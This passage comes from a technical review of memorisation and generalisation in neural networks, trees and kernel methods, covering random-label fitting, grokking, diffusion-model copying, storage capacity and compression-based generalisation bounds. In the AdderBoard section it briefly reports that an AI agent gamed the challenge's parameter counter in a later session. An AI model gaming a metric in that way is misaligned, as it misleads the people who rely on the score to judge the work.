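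A model's accuracy can fall because some answers have become more or less common, even if the way it generalises isn't at fault. Accuracy on the old data and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of patients who don't have a disease and 60 per cent of those who do. If 20 per cent of patients have the disease, the model's accuracy is 88 per cent. If 50 per cent have it, accuracy falls to 77.5 per cent, although the model's success rate for each group hasn't changed. A tree, a network or a doctor with those two success rates would show the same drop.

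The relationship between inputs and answers may also change. If a bank changes its lending rules, no model can learn the new rules from last year's data.

Later benchmarks also give mixed results. TabReD, which Rubachev and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on industrial data from later dates than the training data. Boosted trees and fairly simple networks did best, and the methods ranked differently than they did on randomly chosen test rows. The *Beyond IID* results mentioned earlier are similar for large pre-trained models.

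### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of camels, 475 of them standing on sand, and 500 of cows, 475 of them standing on grass. A measurement of the animal's shape gives the correct species 90 per cent of the time, whatever the background.

The photographs on sand in which the animal looks like a cow include about 48 misjudged camels and about 23 cows, so "camel" is still the better answer. Likewise, "cow" is the better answer on grass even when the animal looks like a camel. The most accurate model with these two features therefore uses only the background. It is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of the time on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

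A four-row table, a decision tree and a deep network would all arrive at this model if they fitted the data well, so their shared failure would come from the photographs. Since "sand means camel" is a very compact rule, the failure isn't evidence that they stored individual cases.

Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how an earlier project had trained several models, including neural networks and a system that learned readable rules, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the learned rules was that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively, but using the rule to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. The networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients, partly because the networks might have learned the same pattern without anyone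 being able to see it.

If every camel in the training data stands on sand, fitting the data cannot separate the two features. Xu and colleagues connect this with their condition that the training data cover every direction. When some combinations of features never occur, the data don't meet that condition, and even a linear rule may extrapolate wrongly.

### Altered images that fool both

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Many of these inputs also cause errors in models the attacker never used, which could suggest that the models have something in common.

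In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow altered MNIST digits to fool one model and tested whether they also fooled another. About 79 per cent of the images altered to fool a neural network also fooled a decision tree, but fewer than 1 per cent of those altered to fool the tree fooled the network.

The attack on the network shifted the pixels in whichever direction raised the network's error, whereas the attack on the tree changed only the pixels needed to send the image to a nearby leaf with a different answer. Such a small change has little effect on a network that adds up evidence from hundreds of pixels. The tree's errors on images made to fool the network may also have more to do with the tree itself than with anything it shares with the network, because altering many pixels at once can push some of them across the tree's thresholds by chance. Testing the tree on random changes of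 the same size would help check this.

When adversarial examples do transfer between models, the data may be the reason. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on them with the wrong classes as labels. The new network still classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained faint patterns that are truly associated with each class, and any model that learns those patterns can be fooled by them.

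### Which failures would tell them apart

To learn about the mechanism, one has to look at the wrong answers themselves, because an accuracy score would count them all as equally wrong. At x = 5, an answer near 6.25 suggests that the model is repeating a value from the edge of its data, 14.5 suggests that it is continuing a line, and 2.1 suggests that it is returning an average.

The deletion test described earlier for sums also works here. Suppose the training data for x² contain nothing between 1 and 2. Three methods would fill the gap as follows:

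| Method | x = 1.4 | x = 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully grown tree, or copying the nearest case | 1 | 4 |
| Straight line across the gap | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Squaring | 1.96 | 2.56 |

A jump in the middle of the gap is good evidence for copying. A straight line is harder to interpret, because a model could produce it by blending two stored cases or by using a general formula made of straight pieces. A correct curve inside the gap would be evidence against both copying and straight-line blending, but a model could still produce it by fitting a smooth curve to the points on either side. Testing the model at x = 5 as well would help distinguish such a curve from a rule for squaring.

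For classification, researchers can check whether a tree and a network make mistakes on the same inputs. If each is wrong on 20 per cent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 per cent. A much larger overlap could come from a shared mechanism, but also from mislabelled cases or shortcuts. Researchers would therefore need inputs with reliable labels and no shortcut, and a second network trained from different starting weights to show how often two networks make the same mistakes. If the tree's mistakes matched the first network's about as often as the second network's did, and the wrong answers were also the same, a shared mechanism would be much more plausible.

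## Experiments in which a network can memorise or learn the rule

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows which ones a model could classify by a rule and which it had to memorise. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up the labels. If they draw the labels at random, there is no rule to learn, and if they compute every label from a formula, they know the rule.

### Training on random labels

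Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs a random class. They kept the same photographs, networks and training settings. The networks still learned more than 99 per cent of the labels, and training took only a few times longer at most. Test accuracy, with no special measures against overfitting, was as follows:

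| Network | Weights | Real labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 10.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95 per cent of the random labels.

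These results are a problem for theories that explain generalisation by a model's capacity, which is roughly how well models of that design can fit arbitrary labels. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the classical guarantee is that if the capacity is small enough for the amount of data, training error is probably close to the error on new data for all models of that design at once. But a guarantee that depends only on the design must also cover the run with random labels, where the small Inception network had no training errors and a test error of 90 per cent. It therefore can't rule out an equally high test error on the real labels, where the network's test error was only 14 per cent.

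The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. Two of these are weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, and random cropping of the training images. Removing both reduced the Inception network's test accuracy only from 89 to 86 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the Inception network has. The proof puts the examples in order along a line and adds one unit for each. Each unit outputs zero for all the earlier examples, so its weight can correct the output for its own example without changing theirs. The resulting network is close to a lookup table, with straight lines between the entries. A deep network therefore has room to store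 its training data this way, but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent does so when the labels are real.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the training labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned what they could from the real labels while also memorising the random ones.

### Forests and boosting also fit their data perfectly

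Random forests fitted their training data perfectly long before researchers noticed that deep networks do. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the data, and any given case is in about 63 per cent of the samples. If the trees grow until each leaf holds one case, most trees will have stored any given training case, and their votes will decide the forest's prediction for it.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that perfect fitting can even limit the damage from wrong labels. In one simulation, they scattered 400 points over a square where the right answer was the same everywhere, and gave 80 of the points the wrong label. In another, the answer depended on whether a point was inside a circle, and one label in ten was wrong. They compared forests with AdaBoost, an early form of boosting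 that gives more weight to cases that earlier trees got wrong:

| Method | Share of the square labelled correctly | Error on the circle task (best possible: 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the nearest case | 79% | 20% |
| AdaBoost | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | 94% | 13% |
| One pruned tree | not tested | 18% |

All of these methods except the pruned tree fit every wrong label. Copying the nearest case gives the wrong label to the whole area around each mislabelled point. A single deep tree confines the error to a thin strip. The strips differ from tree to tree, so a vote among many trees removes most of them. The combined answer is smooth except for tiny spikes at the mislabelled points.

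Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found a further similarity between networks and decision trees. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Test error followed the same curve when they added leaves to a single tree and then added more trees. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) objects that the second fall has an older explanation, which is that averaging several trees makes the predictions less erratic whether or not the trees fit their data perfectly. The objection also applies to the simulations above, where much of the result came from voting.

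*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduced the result for partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a kernel method that keeps all its training examples. The Gaussian process fitted the noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well. So a perfect fit doesn't distinguish networks from other methods or show whether a model has stored its cases. Wilson thinks networks are more distinctive in that they learn their own features.

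### Whether simplicity explains the difference

Many functions fit the same training data, and only some of them generalise. Belkin and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they can represent more of these functions, and training tends to find a smooth one with small weights. When they fitted ten points using 40 random features, the overall size of the weights (after scaling) was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was smoother.

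Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling this an application of Occam's razor, because the classical theorems are about simple classes of models. They know of no theorem showing that a single model generalises because its weights are small. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports their caution. Preprocessing the MNIST digits for a kernel method increased the size of the solution from 220 to 390, but halved the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

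Wilson points to a guarantee that does apply to individual models and depends on the number of bits needed to describe them. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a model must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. The guarantee then gives no useful limit on test error, which is correct, since such a model can only guess on new images. If a model trained on the real labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, its test error would probably be at most 26 percentage points above its training error.

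So this guarantee can distinguish the two runs, unlike one based on capacity. But researchers have to choose the code for describing models before they see the data, and which models count as simple depends on that choice. The guarantee also doesn't explain why training on real labels would produce a compressible model.

### What networks learn first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn real and random labels differently. They trained a network 100 times, each time from different starting weights and for one pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each example. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, whereas random examples varied much less in difficulty.

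When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. They also found that dropout, which switches off units at random during training, could hinder memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

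This doesn't show that the shared patterns are general rules. Chatterjee's lookup tables, which only count, also fitted real labels more easily than random ones. Memorising can also involve learning patterns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help a network learn a later task, because the network still picks up properties of the images. This training can also make the later task harder to learn, because the network's later layers become too specialised.

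### Why memorising rare cases can help

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that the most accurate models may have to memorise some of their training data. Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, such as unusual breeds or objects seen from odd angles, and a training set may contain only one example of each. A learner can't distinguish a mistake from the only example of a type that will appear again.

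Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, with 2,000 types that appear once and 500 that appear twice. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that the types seen once will make up 2 × 500 / 10,000, or 10 per cent, of new photographs. A model that treats every example of these types as noise could therefore get up to a tenth of new photographs wrong. This assumes that the answers for the rare types can't be worked out from the common ones. If one rule covers both, the model doesn't need to memorise the rare examples.

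Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured the effect in 2020. They defined an example's memorisation score as the chance that a network classifies it correctly when trained on it, minus the chance when trained without it. To estimate these chances, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. About a third of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing the memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random.

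They also found more than a thousand pairs of images in ImageNet, and a similar number in CIFAR-100, in which a network's success on the test image depended heavily on one memorised training image. The two images often looked very similar. This is direct evidence of case coverage, but for only a small share of the test images. The method can't show how the network classifies the rest. If a test image resembles ten training images, leaving out one of them will hardly matter, even if the network relies entirely on stored cases.

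### Storing facts and learning a rule at the same time

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a task in which a learner must both apply a rule to new inputs and recall "facts" from its training data. Most of the training examples are labelled by the rule, which depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. The other examples are the facts, which have random labels. The learner doesn't know which examples are which.

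A linear model can't do both well, because any change that fits a random label also shifts its boundary everywhere else. A kernel machine can, for example with this measure of similarity:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated, and μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. With 3,000 random features per input, a typical overlap is about 0.02, and its square is about 0.0003. Through the ρ term, thousands of weak overlaps add up to the rule. The ρ² term has little effect unless the model has stored the input, so the model can use it to store facts without disrupting the rule. The result is again smooth with spikes at the stored inputs, like the forests above.

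If a tenth of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per feature, the right balance of the two terms gives perfect recall of the facts and an error of 20.8 per cent on the rule. The best possible error is 20.1 per cent, so memorising the facts adds almost no error here. As the data grow, however, halving the error takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many for the best possible method. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could achieve the faster rate and still remember the facts.

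They also trained convolutional networks on 4,916 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,228 photographs of cars with random ones. They then froze everything but the last layer and refitted that layer with increasing amounts of weight decay. With random, untrained features, the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs left the network unable to reproduce the labels of many of the cars. With a trained four-layer network, the best amount still let it reproduce every car's label. This task was probably easier than most mixtures of rules and facts, because the exceptions were all cars, which look quite different from cats and dogs.

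### Grokking

No rule could predict the facts in these experiments. In arithmetic, a network can either memorise each training answer or compute it. Researchers can tell which by testing it on problems left out of training. Power and colleagues ran this test in *Grokking* (2022) using arithmetic modulo 97, where each answer is the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, 37 + 85 is 122, which leaves a remainder of 25. A full table of answers for any operation on two numbers therefore has at most 97 × 97, or 9,409, entries.

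In their best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of a division table. It got almost all the training answers right within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Someone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training answers.

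The missing half of the table is an unusually clean test of case coverage. With ordinary sums, a model can estimate 37 + 85 by averaging the answers for neighbouring pairs. Here the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 37 is closer to 38 than to 5. The most similar training cases share one of the two numbers but have a different answer (except when dividing 0), so copying one of them would nearly always be wrong. Swapping interchangeable fragments doesn't help either, because no two numbers behave the same way.

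Addition is a slightly weaker test, because 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 have the same answer. If half the table is in the training data, a network that had learned only to swap the numbers would get about half of the missing answers right. A network might also learn to arrange the symbols in order and then interpolate between neighbours. But it would have to work out that order from the answers, which would mean finding a structure common to the whole table.

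On a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network failed to generalise within the allowed training time even when trained on 95 per cent of the answers. So its success at division can't simply be due to the large share of answers it had seen.

In the experiments by Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training. Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest an explanation based on the size of the weights. A network can fit the training answers by memorising them or by computing them, but memorising needs larger weights as the number of answers grows, while computing does not. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and weight decay then gradually moves it towards the solution with smaller weights. Grokking can also happen without weight decay,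 so weight decay is unlikely to be the only cause.

If the explanation is right, there should be a minimum amount of data below which the network doesn't keep the rule. Suppose storing each answer takes 1 unit and storing the rule takes 3,000. With 2,000 training answers, memorising takes less, and with 4,000, the rule does. Power and colleagues had already seen training times rise steeply as the data shrank. In a task that involved combining rearrangements of five objects, with about 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing another 1 per cent of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

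Varma and colleagues then took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on fewer examples. When the number of examples was below the threshold, accuracy on the missing answers fell back to a low level. They called this fall ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay penalises both solutions more. A model that relied on coverage should also get worse with less data, but gradually.

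Researchers have since identified the procedure that some of these networks use for modular addition, which confirms that those networks compute the answers rather than recalling them. The experiments show that a network can learn an exact rule through ordinary training, but the training data were small, error-free tables repeated many times.

### Language models that generalise before they memorise

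Language models can learn in the opposite order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on artificial languages. One language has six categories of ten words, and each sentence contains one word from each category in one of two permitted orders, which gives 2 × 10⁶ grammatical sentences. A model that has learned the grammar but memorised nothing about its training sentences should give each grammatical sentence a probability of 1 in 2 million, a surprisal of about 20.9 bits. If it gives training sentences a higher probability, it must have memorised something about them.

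At first, the three models improved equally on training sentences and new ones, approaching 20.9 bits for both. The smallest model stayed near that level for a million steps. The two larger models then gave higher probability to training sentences and lower probability to new grammatical sentences.

In another language, words from category M always came before words from category N. Wang and colleagues tested artificial words whose internal numbers lay between those of real words. Early in training, the model predicted a word from N after artificial words near the middle of category M, even though no real word was there. The largest model later stopped doing this, though it still mostly handled the real words correctly. It had learned the category and then partly replaced it with what it learned about particular words.

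These results count against a proposal by Morris and colleagues that language models begin to generalise only once they have filled their capacity for memorising. The difference from grokking probably comes from the task. Knowing the category of one word immediately helps a model predict the next, whereas knowing only one of the two numbers in a modular sum doesn't help it predict the answer. The language task is also a weaker test of coverage, because words in the same category are interchangeable and a model could handle new sentences by swapping words in sentences it has already seen.

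### When image generators stop copying

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. A model that fit its training data perfectly would remove noise by averaging the training images, giving the most weight to those closest to the noisy image. As the noise disappears, a single training image gets almost all the weight, so the model would only produce copies. A diffusion model can create new images only if it doesn't reach this perfect fit.

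In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on image sets of digits, clothes, photographs and churches, varying the number of training images, and compared each generated image with the nearest training image and with other generated images. With few training images, the models mostly made copies. As the number grew, copies became rarer and new images more common. Over a short range in between, the models produced more images that resembled other generated images but no training image. Larger models needed more training images before they stopped copying, presumably because they could store more.

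Training time also affects whether a model memorises or generalises. Bonnaire and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models began to produce good new images after roughly the same amount of training, whatever the size of the training set. The models started copying training images later, after an amount of training that grew in proportion to the number of images in the set. With a large enough set, a model therefore generalises for a long period before it starts to copy.

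An image that differs from every training image could still be a combination of stored parts. Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023) devised a stronger test by training two diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With small sets, the two models produced different faces, close to their own training images. With about 100,000 images each, they produced nearly identical faces when they started from the same noise. The models must have learned something about faces that didn't depend on which photographs each had seen.

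Large image generators can still copy individual training images. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the image generator Stable Diffusion could reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly. They had searched the images that appeared most often in its training data.

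## Measuring whether a network has compressed its data

Storing training cases takes more information than storing a short rule. So if researchers can measure how much information a network holds, they can rule out some kinds of storage without knowing how the network works. By these measurements, networks often compress their data heavily. But decision trees and collections of heuristics also compress data, so a network could do this without having found the true rule.

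### Description length

Imagine sending a dataset to someone who already has the inputs and needs the answers. You send a model, followed by whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover every answer exactly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total number of bits, called the description length, as

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to send the model, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to send the data once the receiver has the model. The best model has the smallest total, L(M) + L(D | M).

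There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and the largest sum is 1,998, so each sum takes 11 bits and a plain table of all the sums takes 11 million. If you send the table as the model, the receiver needs no corrections, but you have still sent 11 million bits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that any lookup table that memorises the data moves the bits from the data to the model without saving any.

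A model can save bits without getting any sums right. Suppose it stores only a table for adding the last digits, which has 100 entries and takes about 400 bits. The last digit narrows the possible answers to a tenth, which saves about 3.3 bits per sum, or 3.3 million bits over a million sums.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a string of a million ones, but a program that prints a random string can't be much shorter than the string itself. No method can calculate this length for all data, but compressing the data gives an upper limit.

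### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training transformers on data with no patterns. Each training example was a string of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits of information.

Morris and colleagues then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the trained network's predictions. If the network gives the correct token a probability of one half, encoding that token takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the network must have stored 10 bits about it. They added up these savings over the whole dataset. The networks memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets the total levelled off, and the researchers took that level as the network's capacity.

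Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the weights and other learned numbers). Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for networks with 16-bit numbers. Individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9, averaging 3.5. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.8, so the networks used very little of the extra precision for storage.

The number of bits a network can store per parameter varies with the task and the type of network. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits for small transformers trained on random labels. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

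At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 3 million parameters to store the million sums. A network with 10,000 parameters could store about 36,000 bits, so if it got every sum right, it would almost certainly have compressed them. We can't be certain from this estimate, because 3.6 bits is a lower bound on capacity. But the network can't store more than the size of its file, and ten thousand 32-bit numbers take 320,000 bits, about 3 per cent of the table.

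Some trained networks are far smaller than this. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Two AI coding agents began with networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. evindor's *MicroAdder* has 57 parameters and, after training from scratch, got all 10,010 test sums right. At 32 bits each, its parameters take 1,824 bits, while a lookup table would need an entry for each of the 10^20 pairs of numbers.

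But the parameter count leaves out part of the description. The networks' designers choose a layout and a way of marking each digit's position that suit addition, and those choices carry information about the task. Liu guesses in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network, which processes the digits in sequence, could need fewer than ten parameters. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a transformer with five parameters that passes the AdderBoard test without training. In its next session, the agent gamed the parameter counter.

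The same arithmetic limits how much text a language model can store word for word. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token, enough for only a tiny share of its training text. It could still hold many common phrases and fragments, which might be enough for case coverage.

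Morris and colleagues also tried to separate what a model had memorised about a particular passage from what it knew about language in general, by comparing it with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 50 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 30, they count 20 bits as memorised. When the training set was large and contained no duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as new ones. Completing a training passage correctly therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model has memorised it.

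Their proposal, mentioned earlier, is that models generalise only once their capacity is full, because they can then save space only by sharing information between examples. Song and Ye's experiments on modular division also count against it as a general rule. With numbers modulo 113, storing half of the division table takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at their measured capacity. The smallest networks that learned division were only slightly below this size. Somewhat larger ones had room to memorise the training answers but generalised immediately, without memorising them first.

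Song and Ye explain this by how quickly networks memorise and generalise. Small networks took longer to memorise random labels than to learn division. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking, in which a network memorises before it generalises, began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning division. So a network large enough to store a lookup table won't necessarily learn one.

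### Complexity during grokking

Grokking lets researchers measure the same network before and after it generalises, with the number of parameters unchanged. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) uses a measure called the linear mapping number, which extends the count of linear regions to networks with smooth units.

To calculate it, they take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line. If the output also changes in a straight line, the pair scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the output bends. They put the scores for all pairs in a matrix and divide its eigenvalues, ignoring any minus signs, by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the results, then

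linear mapping number = 2^S, where S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

If the inputs form 15 equal groups, with straight lines inside each group and no linear connection between groups, the number is exactly 15.

Liu and colleagues trained small networks on three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining rearrangements of four objects, and comparing two strings of five bits to find where they differ. In all three, the linear mapping number fell steadily after the network had memorised the training answers and before it generalised. Its relationship with the test loss was nearly linear, while that of the size of the weights was more complicated.

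On the bit-string task, the number rose again from 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct methods. For each of the five positions, a network can treat the pairs 0,1 and 1,0 as the same case, which gives three cases per position and 15 in total, or as separate cases, which gives four per position and 20 in total. They didn't check this by looking inside the network.

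Liu and colleagues interpret the linear mapping number as a measure of information, because you could describe the network by listing its linear functions. But those functions share weights, so listing them can take far more space than listing the weights. A falling number shows that the network's behaviour is becoming simpler, but it doesn't measure how many bits are needed to describe the network.

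DeMoss and colleagues measured bits more directly, using the size of a compressed file. The weights contain so much noise from their random starting values that their compressed size hardly changes during training, even when the network goes from memorising to computing. They therefore simplified the weights first, by rounding them and replacing each weight matrix with a simpler one where this saved space, as long as the training loss stayed within a set distance of its original value. They then compressed the result with an ordinary compression program. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the weights without simplifying them.

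They applied the method to transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with weight decay and other penalties on complexity, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without these penalties never generalised, and their compressed size usually stayed high. This supports the idea that the successful networks replaced stored answers with something shorter. It doesn't show that compression caused the generalisation, because the penalties directly encourage simpler weights.

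In prequential coding, you send the answers in sequence, encoding each one with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the same training, so you never need to send the network's weights. For the 12,769 additions modulo 113, each answer takes about 6.8 bits at first. If the network learns the rule after 3,000 answers, the rest need almost no bits and the total is about 20,000, compared with 87,000 for the table. A learner that depends on similar stored cases would continue to use bits on answers that its cases didn't cover.

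This total covers both the data and the network, and researchers had no clear way to work out the network's share. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves an upper limit on that share, and researchers can calculate this limit from the training run alone.

### What a short description guarantees

There are few short descriptions, so a short model is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. The chance that it gets all 1,000 random training examples right is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2^k models can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For 100 bits that is about 10^30 models, so the chance that even one model this inaccurate fits all the examples is below one in a thousand trillion. For 200 bits there are about 10^60 models, and the calculation no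 longer rules out luck.

The general version also allows for training errors. With the description length K in bits, DeMoss and colleagues' bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

DeMoss and colleagues trained their addition networks on about 2,550 examples. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound gives no useful limit unless the network can be described in fewer than about 7,300 bits, or roughly one bit for every 30 of its approximately 200,000 parameters. None of the compressed networks was that small, so the bound was vacuous even for networks that had learned the rule.

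A program for addition modulo 113 could easily fit into 1,000 bits. The bound would then limit the test error to 37 per cent, far above the program's real error of zero. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the underlying difficulty. A program's length is easy to measure, but researchers have no equally clear way to measure the complexity of the function a network computes.

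*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presents the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. The method restricts how the weights can change during training and describes only the difference between the trained weights and their random starting values. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than random guessing, which is a low standard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, so a bound of 15 bits would be non-vacuous. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that these early bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and that these versions wrote ungrammatical text.

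One obstacle was having too few training examples. A model with a billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits, and the simple bound above would need about 1.4 billion examples to give any limit, so a few million documents are far too few. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* counts tokens instead of documents and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Counting tokens requires different mathematics because each token in a text depends on the ones before it.

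Later bounds improve as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models seem to store less information per parameter, and their loss varies less from token to token, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained once on the same 2 billion tokens. Its bound and the true test loss both fall as the models get larger. The paper attributes this to larger models reaching a lower training loss without keeping disproportionately more information from the training data.

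*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* claims that its results disprove the view that larger language models are just better at regurgitating their training data. The results are evidence against verbatim storage, since a model that stored more text would need a longer description. But the bound depends only on the length of that description and the training loss, so a compact set of heuristics gets the same guarantee as a single general rule if both are equal on those two measures. The guarantee also covers only new text from the same source as the training data.

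### Why training might find short descriptions

Random networks may favour simple functions before any training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies networks with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and a yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. Random weights produced some of these functions much more often than others. If all the functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. All of the likely functions were simple, as measured by how well their list of 128 outputs compresses.

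A function can be simple in this sense without following a general rule. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that random networks favour functions that give the same output for most inputs. A function that is 1 for only three of the 128 inputs takes about 18 bits to describe once you know how many exceptions there are, but it is a constant with three stored exceptions. Parity has a very short rule, but it is 1 for exactly half of the inputs and so has the highest possible entropy.

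*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) connects this preference to the guarantees above. If a learner gives a function high probability before training, and that function fits the data, the limit on its test error is lower. The preference therefore helps only if the functions it favours fit the data.

These results concern random weights, and training may not produce functions in the same proportions. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius argues that exponentially more weight settings implement a simple function than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple one. In the same discussion, Dmitry objects that it matters more whether gradient descent can reach a solution step by step. His main example is parity, which a very compact network can compute, although ordinary training fails to find that network. Lucius agrees and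 calls his account a simplified first version.

The procedure view of networks needs some preference of this kind. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman compares training to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, but Furman hypothesises that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by a different route.

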